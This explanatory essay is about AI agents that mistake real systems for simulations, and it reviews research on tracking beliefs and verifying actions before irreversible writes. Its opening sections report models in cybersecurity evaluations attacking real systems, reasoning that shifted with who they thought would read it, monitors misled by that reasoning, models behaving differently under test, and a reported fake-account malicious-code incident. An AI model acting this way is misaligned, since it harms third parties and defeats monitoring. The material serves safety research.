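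Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave an initial explanation of the incidents on July 30. The September 9 assessment revised that explanation and added a fourth, earlier incident.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| What the models believed | They believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated | Their written reasoning isn't enough to establish what they believed |
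| What went wrong | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment | The configuration error also exposed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| The model that stopped | An encouraging sign about newer models | Possibly a lucky outcome, since it rarely stopped in replays |

The July explanation has some merit. Designers of these exercises deliberately include realistic details, so a realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that a system is real. A good staging environment poses the same difficulty. But the explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims on that reasoning.

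Researchers took the tool outputs from a Claude Mythos 5 run and gave them one at a time, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model clearly made that judgment only three times, or for 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

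Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may be reasonable rather than a result of bias. The original model's instructions mentioned a simulation, and its run did start inside one. The separate instances lacked this information and had to answer a direct question about each output, while the original model could carry on with its task.

Even so, evidence should add up. Suppose a model begins with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation and then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely in a real system as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds of a real system by 1,024, which makes the two possibilities about equally likely. In practice, observations are rarely so independent, because one very elaborate simulation could explain many of them. But a model that weighed the evidence fairly should still have become less certain of the simulation over time.

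Mythos 5 became more certain as it worked that its actions would not affect real systems. Researchers paused the log at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after it had committed to a plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15%. The figure dropped to almost zero after the first compaction of its context, then rose to about 40% after the second. Compaction summarizes the earlier context without adding evidence about the outside world, so these last two shifts probably reflect what the summaries kept or left out.

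The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under normal conditions, but in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note. The effect isn't large, but it is another reason to doubt that the model's statements simply reported what it believed.

A change in what the model wrote didn't necessarily change what it did. In one set of replays, researchers inserted signs that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When researchers inserted an explicit statement that the address was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

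### The model that stopped

An internal research model took the question more seriously than Mythos 5 did. When its assigned target disappeared, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Some security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast, and a well-known public storage site was missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

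The model also seems to have read this evidence with a bias. Separate instances judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet, while the original model judged only 31% that way. Much later, the model recognized a real company's name, declared the company's systems outside the exercise, and stopped acting on them.

In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. For the September assessment, researchers repeatedly replayed the run from the same point, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It stopped in none of them when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and in all of them when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that described the target as real.

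A rate of 5.5% doesn't necessarily mean the model would have continued for long. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about even odds of stopping within 130 actions. But if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Even an agent that recognizes a system as real can mistake it for part of its task. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in 89% of its answers, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Adding a record showing that the business was years old only reduced the share of replays in which the model contacted the site from 69% to 67%, because the record didn't show whether the site was part of the task. The share fell to 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and to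 zero when a message from the operator prohibited it.

### How the mistake can mislead a monitor or a test

A second model that checks the agent's work can adopt the same false belief. An automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the log of the Mythos 5 run flagged only about 1% of the actions. The agent's reasoning described everything as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the internal model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

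It is also hard to test whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true in this test. A separate incident with Mythos 5 during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute raised a similar difficulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

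Training may encourage the mistake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may lean toward concluding that it is in one whenever it is uncertain. In those environments the conclusion is usually correct, and a reckless action does no real harm that would reveal the mistake.

### When instructions and evidence disagree

Xu and Wu's distinction between rules and descriptions also applies here. "You have no internet access" is a description, while "Use only the systems named in this task" is a rule that still holds if the network turns out to be real. The instructions in Anthropic's exercises included the description but no such rule. Anthropic thinks that clear limits on which systems the models could touch would probably have prevented the incidents.

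When evidence contradicts a description of the environment, an agent can still take actions that would be acceptable whichever is right. Reading a database's environment label is normally acceptable in both staging and production, so the agent can go ahead. Deleting the database is acceptable only in staging, so the agent should wait until it has confirmed which environment it is in. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of those steps was itself harmful, but this reasoning is a poor check, because an action can work in both cases and still be unacceptable in one.

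The agent also shouldn't dismiss a small probability of being in production. If a deletion gains 1 unit of value in staging but loses 1,000 in production, the agent should hold back whenever the probability of production is above about 0.1%. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5% in one exchange. They asked why it was proceeding anyway, and it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% "or less". Even 1% is about ten times the threshold in this example.

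Mistaking production for a test can do much more harm than the reverse, so the agent should require stronger evidence that it is in a test than that it is in production. This also gives some protection against deception. An attacker could use a web page to convince the agent that it is in a test, and the agent might then do something destructive. An agent wrongly convinced that it is in production would usually just stop and ask.

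An overcautious agent, however, is not much use. Test systems exist so that people can delete and break things, and a cybersecurity exercise measures little if the model refuses to take part. Anthropic faced a similar tradeoff when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave one version tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded it for accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second, which its employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake, because training with more of them reduces biased reasoning and probably doesn't cause the laziness it had feared.

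Agents are more likely to stop when they have an acceptable way to do so. In another experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the program running it prevented it from stopping.

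Reminders work best immediately before an action. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. A program could therefore attach the name of the environment and the limits of the task to each proposed write, instead of stating them once at the start. For irreversible writes, a token that works only in staging is safer than any reminder, because it blocks writes to production even if the agent mistakes production for staging.

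## Recording beliefs and choosing which to check

In most of the incidents so far, one read action would have exposed the mistake, but that read is much harder to identify beforehand than afterward. An agent about to delete the old project folder could check for open files, backups, scheduled jobs and links from other folders, and still miss the fact that matters. It needs a way to choose what to check, and choosing is easier if it records what it believes and how sure it is.

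### Probabilities calculated outside the model

The most literal record of an agent's beliefs is the POMDP belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), an ordinary program updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The language model receives only the current probabilities, a fixed description of the task and a rule for choosing an action, without the earlier actions and observations.

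Two histories that support the same probabilities should lead to the same action, but a language model may respond differently because one history is longer or worded differently. Hiding the history from the model prevents this, but the model may still choose a poor action based on the probabilities it gets.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe is a bad bet, with an expected result of:

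0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

If a second reading agrees with the first, the probability rises to 97% and the expected result to about +6.7.

OpenAI's GPT-4o started with one reading and always opened a door immediately, even when the researchers had it record its beliefs in its own words. It succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes (80%) with or without these notes. When it was given the engine's probabilities, it listened another 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 (95%). The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the same setup succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%) in a second run.

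In the other test, the agent had to break into a simulated network of six machines without knowing which were vulnerable. The agent that kept its own written notes had the highest average score, 7.9 points, compared with −2.8 for the agent with the engine, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The paper's abstract reports better scores with the engine in both tasks, which this result doesn't support.

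### What the engine must know in advance

The engine can't start without four things:

- a list of every possible state
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- the probability of each observation in each state
- the probability of each state at the start

The rules of the tiger problem provide all four, whereas an agent working on a file server is given none of them. If each of the forty files in the old project folder can be open or closed, that alone gives 2⁴⁰ states, or more than a trillion. A program could track each file separately, but only by assuming that people open files independently, and they often open several together. Nobody has measured how likely a colleague is to open a file in the next minute, or how often a website shows an old price. *PABU* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by training a model to update a short written belief instead.

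Leaving a state off the list is worse than getting a probability slightly wrong. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the engine can't assign any probability to a state that its designers forgot. If it receives an observation that its model rules out, it flags the event for a person and continues with an arbitrary belief. The language model might have recognized the unexpected observation from general knowledge, but it doesn't receive it. The engine therefore suits closed systems with well-documented behavior better than a shared drive or the web.

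### Written beliefs with labels

*Agent-BRACE* labels statements about the environment on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown" instead of assigning exact probabilities. One model updates the labeled statements, and a second uses them, along with the goal and the latest observation, to choose the next action. Nobody has to supply transition probabilities, but both models need training. Part of that training rewards statements that match the environment's true state, which is easy to arrange in a game but hard on a company's servers.

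A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 completed an average of 79.3% of tasks across three kinds of text game with this method, compared with 74.0% when the researchers trained it to choose actions directly. The method scored lower on the cooking game, at 69.0% against 75.5%. The labels became more accurate as each game went on. Their Brier score, a measure of error that is zero for perfect forecasts, fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of statements marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%.

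Labels like these show which beliefs are doubtful, but a doubtful belief isn't always worth checking. For example, an agent may not know how full the disk is, but disk usage doesn't affect whether it can safely delete the folder.

### How EnvProbe scores a belief

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe that ranks beliefs by how much they need checking. The agent keeps a table of belief fields, each holding one fact, such as whether a backup exists. At every step:

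1. The model updates the table and reports, for each field, its confidence and how long ago it last checked.
2. A program gives every field a score.
3. If the highest score is at least 1.5 and the agent has probes left, it probes that field and writes the answer into the table.
4. Otherwise, it takes the next action in its task.

The budget for probes is a quarter of the available steps, rounded down, so an agent with 30 steps gets 7 probes. Each probe uses up a step that the agent could have spent on the task. The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

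ρ = c + d + s + u

- Criticality, c, is how important the fact is to the whole task, relative to the most important fact.
- Dependency, d, is 1 if the next action depends directly on the fact, 0.5 if it depends on it indirectly and 0 if it doesn't depend on it.
- Staleness, s, is the number of steps since the last check divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1.
- Uncertainty, u, is 1 minus the model's reported confidence.

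Suppose the agent's next action is to delete the old project folder, and its table holds three beliefs (the figures are illustrative):

| Belief | c | d | s | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup exists | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 (2 steps) | 0.05 (95% confident) | 2.25 |
| Nobody has a file open | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 (6 steps) | 0.30 (70% confident) | 2.70 |
| The disk is 90% full | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 (12 steps) | 0.50 (50% confident) | 1.70 |

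The agent checks for open files first and the backup second. If the scores used only criticality and dependency, they would be 2.0 for the backup, 1.8 for open files and 0.2 for the disk, so the agent would check the backup first. If the model is 95% confident that there is a backup only because old projects usually have one, using its self-reported confidence has delayed the more important check.

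The example also shows a weakness in adding the four parts. The disk scores above the threshold although it is irrelevant to the deletion. Once the agent has confirmed the backup, that field still scores 2.0, because checking a fact doesn't make it less critical. Under the published rule, the agent would keep rechecking the backup and the open files until it had used all seven probes, and only then delete the folder. Multiplying importance by doubt would avoid this, because the product is zero when no doubt remains.

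### Comparisons with simpler ways of probing

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe in three simulated environments where facts change during the task. ToolDAGWorld is a workflow of software tools that depend on one another and can become inactive. ObjectStateWorld has rooms with movable objects and locks, and GraphNavWorld is a network of places whose connections open and close. The agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The main measure was the share of beliefs that were correct at the end:

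| Environment | EnvProbe | Probes at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ToolDAGWorld | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| ObjectStateWorld and GraphNavWorld | 34.1% | 30.3% |
| All three | 37.1% | 30.6% |

EnvProbe clearly beat probing at regular intervals, although most of the agent's beliefs were still wrong at the end.

The comparison with random probing is less clear. In ObjectStateWorld and GraphNavWorld, 73.5% of EnvProbe's probes corrected a wrong belief, compared with 55.0% of random ones. Across all three environments, the figures were 47.7% and 46.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. EnvProbe's pooled figure is low because its recorded rate in ToolDAGWorld was zero. Song and Cai attribute the zero to a scoring problem there, and a true rate of zero would be hard to reconcile with the gain of almost 12 points in accuracy.

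Song and Cai don't directly compare EnvProbe with no probing. In a separate comparison for ObjectStateWorld and GraphNavWorld, an agent that never probed ended with 35.2% of its beliefs correct, slightly more than EnvProbe's 34.1%. But scores for the same method vary between the paper's comparisons, so these results don't show whether EnvProbe was better or worse than no probing in these two environments.

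More accurate beliefs also didn't always lead to more completed tasks. In ToolDAGWorld, EnvProbe completed 20.5% of tasks, fewer than the agent that probed at regular intervals. Song and Cai explain the conflict with an upper limit on the chance of success:

chance of success ≤ η × (H − P) ÷ K

H is the number of steps, P the number spent on probes, K the number of effective actions the task requires and η the highest chance that any one action is effective. Suppose a task requires nine effective actions in 30 steps and each action has a 30% chance of being effective. Without probes, the formula sets no limit below 100%. With seven probes, the limit drops to about 77%. The probes help only if better information makes up for the lost steps by raising each remaining action's chance of being effective.

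### Whether the model's own doubts helped

To find out which parts of the score mattered, Song and Cai removed them in turn and reran ToolDAGWorld:

| Parts used | Beliefs correct at the end | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| Without criticality | 27.1% | clear difference, direction not reported |
| Without dependency | 31.0% | clear difference, direction not reported |
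| Without staleness | 40.5% | no clear difference |
| Without uncertainty | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Criticality and dependency only | 49.1% | 15.9% |

Criticality and dependency did the most to keep the table accurate. Reported uncertainty made the table less accurate, but the agent completed more tasks with it than without it. Song and Cai suggest that without the uncertainty term the agent spent too many steps on checks. But that term is never negative in the formula, so removing it can only lower the scores, which should trigger fewer probes. The fall to 8.2% therefore remains unexplained. The difference between 15.9% and 20.5% may be due to chance.

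Uncertainty misdirected the probes, probably because the model was often confidently wrong. Song and Cai's main estimate is that 92.4% of the beliefs it reported with at least 70% confidence were false. An agent that checks only what it doubts would never check those beliefs. This result may not carry over to stronger models, which may judge their own confidence better than GPT-4o mini does. The reported staleness is easier to improve, since a program can count the steps since each check.

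Real probes are also less reliable than the ones in this experiment, which always returned the truth. A list of bookings that is out of date can omit a ticket that exists, and EnvProbe would record the wrong answer in its table as fact. EnvProbe also can't check a belief that isn't in the table. If the table has no field for the nightly report that reads from the old project folder, no scoring rule will lead the agent to look for that report.

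### BLACKSWAN and the dinner bill

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* describes a system, BLACKSWAN, that needs no table. It works out what to check from each write that the agent proposes. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. An agent that looks for support would confirm the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation, find both correct, and charge someone who had canceled by message. If there were five names on the invitation, BLACKSWAN might proceed like this:

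1. Propose: the agent writes code that charges each of the five people a fifth of the bill. The program recognizes a write and holds it back.
2. Expect: the model states what the code should accomplish, namely that everyone who attended pays an equal share.
3. Suspect: before making any new observation, the model lists up to five specific ways the code could be wrong. One is that somebody on the invitation didn't come.
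4. Test: the agent tries to settle each suspicion from its earlier observations or with new read actions. It searches the user's messages and finds the cancellation.
5. Decide: the model marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, which means that it couldn't be settled. One confirmed suspicion is enough to stop the code. The agent then drafts a version for four people, which goes through the same steps.

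The instructions for the third step suggest checking whether the code acts on the wrong object, misses some objects, uses a wrong value or leaves out part of the user's request. They also suggest checking whether something already in the environment, such as an item left in a shopping cart, could change the result.

The model has to list its suspicions before it starts investigating. The researchers worry that a model that comes up with suspicions while it investigates will favor those it can easily dismiss. The model also has to give a verdict on every suspicion, so it can't skip an awkward one.

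A check on proposed writes can't catch a write that the agent never proposes, so when the agent tries to end its task, BLACKSWAN asks the model which parts of the request are still undone. On the harder AppWorld tasks, BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks. ACCORD, the earlier system in which a second model examines each write, left 24.9.

### AppWorld results and cost

BLACKSWAN completed 84.7% of the harder AppWorld tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B:

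| Method | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 58.4% | $0.047 |
| ACCORD, as rebuilt by the BLACKSWAN researchers | 63.5% | $0.130 |
| ACCORD, as originally reported | 69.8% | not reported |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | $0.447 |

The researchers rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code wasn't public. Their version completed 63.5% of tasks when its prompt contained one worked example and 71.9% when it contained three. BLACKSWAN's lead is therefore about 21 or 13 points, depending on which prompt makes the fairer comparison.

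BLACKSWAN also beat both alternatives with every other model tested, though its lead was smaller when the plain agent was already strong. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it completed 83.5% of the harder tasks, compared with 77.5% for the plain agent. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 38.1% to 50.8%.

The checks made each task about 9.4 times as expensive as it was with the plain agent. Per 100 tasks, BLACKSWAN cost $40 more and completed about 26 more tasks, or roughly $1.50 for each additional success. BLACKSWAN applies the same procedure to every task, though the extra expense is cheap if a mistake would send money to the wrong person and wasteful if the agent is only renaming a playlist.

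### Evidence for an action or against it

The researchers argue that an agent should look for evidence against an action instead of evidence for it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that any number of white swans can't prove that all swans are white, while a single black one disproves it. To test the idea, they compared four versions of BLACKSWAN on the harder AppWorld tasks, with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

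| Question put to the model | List finished before looking | Points formed while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong gained 5.6 points when the model finished its list first, but only 0.1 points when it didn't. So the argument holds only when the two are combined. The 5.6-point gain is somewhat uncertain because results for the full system varied by about 3 points between runs.

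Much of BLACKSWAN's advantage over the plain agent doesn't depend on the direction of the question. Without extended reasoning, the plain agent completed 48.0% of these tasks in the main experiment, far below the weakest of the four versions. All four versions check every write before running it, read a command's documentation before using it, and match the words of the request to the available commands. The experiment doesn't measure these features separately.

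BLACKSWAN and ACCORD differ in how thoroughly they check as well as in how their checks are directed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of direction. BLACKSWAN made 0.76 new reads per check on tasks it completed and 0.91 on tasks it failed, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for ACCORD. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, no check had read anything from the app where the error lay, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's. ACCORD might do better if it simply looked in more places.

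More reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. With extended reasoning turned off, BLACKSWAN generated about 7,300 tokens per task and completed 81.5% of the harder tasks. ACCORD, with extended reasoning on, generated about 10,500 tokens per task and completed 63.5%.

By Bayes' rule, a read is useful if its result would probably differ depending on whether the action is right or wrong, whatever question prompted the read. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone on the dinner invitation didn't come. Confirming the amount of the bill leaves that chance at 10%, because the amount is the same either way. Searching messages with a method that finds 80% of cancellations lowers the chance to about 2% if the search finds none. An agent that asks what must be true could make the same search, since that includes "everyone on the invitation came". Asking what could be wrong probably just makes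 the agent more likely to think of the search.

A search for support can repeat the original mistake, as one task from the paper shows. The user wants to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers have canceled by email. Both agents search for "cancel meeting" and find two emails. ACCORD's second model then searches for "cancel", finds the same two cancellations and approves the result. BLACKSWAN lists the possibility that somebody used different words, tries several alternatives, and finds a third email titled "Skip this time?". The researchers picked this example from a single run of each agent, so it explains the difference but doesn't show how often it occurs.

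### Suspicions that nobody can settle

BLACKSWAN lets a write go ahead if every suspicion has been dismissed or deferred. The paper justifies this with the example of a network failure. An agent can't know in advance whether its request will get through, so a rule that blocked writes while any suspicion was open would block nearly all of them.

But a suspicion can also remain open because the agent can't see the relevant fact. Suppose the agent suspects that the old project folder has no backup but can't access the backup server to check. It defers the suspicion and deletes the folder. The researchers say their method requires justification for executing an action, whereas ACCORD requires justification for stopping one. But both systems allow the write when the agent can't observe the relevant fact.

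The instructions also tell the model to defer any suspicion based only on a different reading of the user's words. If the server holds two old projects and the user could have meant either, BLACKSWAN may recognize the ambiguity and still delete one of them.

Two other settings also weaken the protection. After three redrafts, the agent runs its latest version even if a confirmed suspicion about it remains unresolved. And if the model tries to run the proposed write as one of its tests, the program skips the test and marks every suspicion as deferred, on the grounds that only the write itself can settle them. The write then goes ahead as if it had been approved.

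On AppWorld, these choices cost little, since an agent that holds back fails the task just as surely as one that makes a mistake. The researchers didn't test a stricter rule. One possibility is to respond according to why the suspicion is still open:

| Why it is still open | Example | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action can settle it | The server may time out during the deletion | Go ahead, then check the result |
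| The agent's tools can't reveal the fact | The backup server is out of reach | Move the folder to the trash instead, or ask someone with access |
| The request has two meanings | There are two old projects | Ask the user |

Even the first response needs an exception for irreversible actions. If a deletion stops halfway, the agent can check which files are gone, but checking won't bring them back.

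## What one more observation is worth

To avoid BLACKSWAN's overhead on checks that don't matter, an agent has to estimate how useful a check will be before making it. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information, meaning how much the expected result improves when the agent decides after an observation rather than before it.

### Why a free observation can't lower the expected result

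Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a short proof from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Let U(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the environment is in state s. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the best average:

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) U(a, s)

An agent that first makes an observation, with possible results o, can choose a different action for each result:

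V(after looking) = Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s | o) U(a, s)

The value of information is the difference between the two. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent could look, ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway. It would then expect exactly V(now), because the probabilities after each result average out to the probabilities before it.
2. An agent that uses the result picks the best action in each case, so it expects at least as much. The value of information is therefore never negative.
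3. If the same action is best after every result, using the result gains nothing, and the value is zero. If some possible result makes a different action better, the value is positive.
4. Looking is worthwhile if this value exceeds the cost of looking.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that looking doesn't change the state, and that the decision maker will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. The first assumption can fail. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives a software example, the read receipt, which tells the sender that someone has seen a message.

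Skyrms also found a version of the theorem in unpublished notes from the 1920s by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey considered choices that can vary by small amounts, such as how much money to set aside. In these cases, any relevant observation shifts the best choice slightly and so has some value. Deleting a folder is all or nothing, so a relevant observation may leave the best choice unchanged and be worth nothing.

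### The folder example in numbers

Suppose that deleting the old project folder gains 10 if nobody is using it and loses 1,000 if somebody is. The chance that it is in use is 5%. A read costs 1, and a reliable answer from the user costs 5 (all these figures are illustrative). If the read is also perfectly reliable, the agent has these options:

| Option | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
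| Delete at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −40.5 |
| Hold back | nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Read, then delete if the folder is free | 0.95 × 10 − 1 | 8.5 |
| Ask, then delete if the folder is free | 0.95 × 10 − 5 | 4.5 |

Without more information, the agent's best choice is to hold back. The read and the user's answer each improve on that by 9.5, not counting the time and effort they take, so the agent should choose whichever takes less.

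An agent that acts whenever it is at least 95% sure would delete the folder at once. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize such confidence thresholds because each task needs its own tuning. They instead had agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the burden on the user. In four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

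Now suppose that the read misses 20% of the cases in which the folder is in use:

1. The read finds nothing if the folder is free or if the read misses the use. The chance of this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96.
2. After such a clean read, the chance that the folder is in use is 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04%.
3. Deleting then has an expected result of 0.9896 × 10 − 0.0104 × 1,000, or about −0.5.
4. The agent should therefore hold back after a clean read, and it should obviously hold back if the read finds someone using the folder.

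No result of the read would change the action, so the read is wasted. Asking is now the best option, at 4.5. The read cut the risk by almost four fifths, but deletion is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.99%. With these figures, a single read is worth making if it misses fewer than 17% of cases, and it beats asking if it misses fewer than 8%.

Judging reads one at a time can be misleading, however. Suppose the agent has several different reads, each of which costs 1 and misses 20% of cases independently of the others. It stops as soon as one of them finds someone using the folder:

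| Maximum number of reads | Chance of use if all are clean | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.6 |

Planning to make three reads is better than asking, but a single read is worthless on its own, so an agent that considered only its next step would never start. The agent should stop after three because a fourth read would take more effort than it saves. This holds only if the reads fail independently. If a command always misses programs on other machines, running it three times wouldn't help.

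An agent can also learn by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for what an assistant learns when the user corrects its action. If the agent moves the folder to the trash and a colleague complains, it learns that the folder was in use, with a loss much smaller than 1,000.

### The numbers an agent doesn't have

A real agent lacks four values: the chance that the folder is in use, how often its read fails to detect that use, how bad the loss would be, and how much an interruption would inconvenience the user. The user or the designer can estimate the last two, but the two probabilities are harder to estimate.

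A rough estimate of the chance of use is enough if the read is perfect, because reading first is then the best option anywhere between 0.1% and 90%. With the read that misses 20% of cases, the agent needs a more precise estimate. A single read is worthless if the chance of use is 5%, but if the chance is 1%, reading has an expected result of 6.9, compared with 4.9 for asking. The agent would have to tell 1% from 5%, and know the miss rate of a command that probably nobody has tested.

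*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies whether a model can do the calculation when given the inputs. In one test, a prize is in one of three boxes. The agent can check a box, which shrinks the prize by a known proportion, or guess, which ends the task. If each check leaves 80% of the prize, the best policy is to guess once a box is more than 80% likely to hold the prize, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

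Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the best policy in 94% of games when its prompt included the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. The 23% isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because no agent could reliably follow that policy without the probabilities. Even a small model can do the calculation when given the probabilities, but it needs extended reasoning. With that turned off, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the same probabilities in its prompt.

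The model's own estimates were a poor substitute. Its stated chance of answering a trivia question correctly without searching was off by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to earlier answers reduced the error to about 3 points but raised the average reward on the trivia task only from 0.283 to 0.293. Such a correction also requires many past cases with known outcomes, which an agent that rarely deletes shared folders won't have.

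Training on rewards didn't teach the model to weigh the cost of testing either. In a task about reading data files, it could test a file's format first or run its code straight away. It always tested first, both before and after ordinary training, however much the tests cost. Only the versions given estimated probabilities for each format adjusted their testing to the cost.

### Every choice tried in a simulator

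Instead of estimating these inputs, researchers can measure what each choice leads to. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools and talks to a user. They saved 1,036 decision points from its runs. At each one they:

1. copied the environment
2. made the agent spend its next turn on one kind of action: asking the user, searching, acting reversibly or committing to an irreversible change
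3. let the agent finish the task without restrictions
4. recorded the outcome, and repeated the process for every other kind of action allowed at that point

This produced 3,115 outcomes. An ordinary log shows only what followed from the choice the agent made, so it can't reveal whether a question would have prevented a failure. The researchers scored each outcome with a simple formula:

utility = s − λc − ηr

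Here s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction, and r indicates whether the agent made a critical error, meaning an irreversible change without the required authorization. The weights λ and η were both 1.

A critical error therefore cancels out one success, whereas the loss in the folder example is 100 times the gain. If deleting a folder in use counted as a critical error, this formula would favor deleting at once, with a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 before interaction costs. The formula would need a much larger η for irreversible deletions.

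Liu and colleagues then trained SURE-Act, a small model that predicts the three outcomes for each kind of action and selects the one with the highest utility. It directs a separate agent, whose own model stays unchanged. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1:

| Agent and tasks | Change in score | 95% interval across task families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, task families used in development | +0.034 | −0.019 to +0.080 |
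| Qwen3-8B, new task families | +0.022 | −0.021 to +0.066 |
| Qwen3-4B, new task families | +0.058 | −0.006 to +0.130 |
| Qwen3-14B, new task families | +0.025 | not reported |

The average gains are all positive, but every reported interval includes zero, so the gains may not hold for other kinds of tasks. The agents are also small by current standards. SURE-Act didn't make them safer, as critical errors became slightly more common in all three evaluations with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

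SURE-Act's weak part seems to be its predictions. On saved decision points from new task families, selecting actions by predicted utility did no better than always taking the one kind of action that worked best overall. The method selected asking the user in only 0.36% of decisions, and in 24 matched pairs of cases it rated searching above asking even when only the user had the missing fact.

The training data are noisy because each outcome comes from a single run. Repeating the process changed which choice came out best at 345 of 725 decision points. Single runs can also miss rare disasters, since a deletion with a 5% risk looks like a success 19 times in 20.

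Liu and colleagues prove a related weakness in the part of their training method that teaches SURE-Act to rank choices. It can favor the choice that gives the better result more often, even if the other is better on average. In the folder example, deleting beats holding back 95% of the time, so this part of the training would favor deletion despite its expected result of −40.5.

### Handing control back

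The gains in the table depend on a stopping rule. When SURE-Act proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, the program ignores the third proposal and lets the agent finish the task alone.

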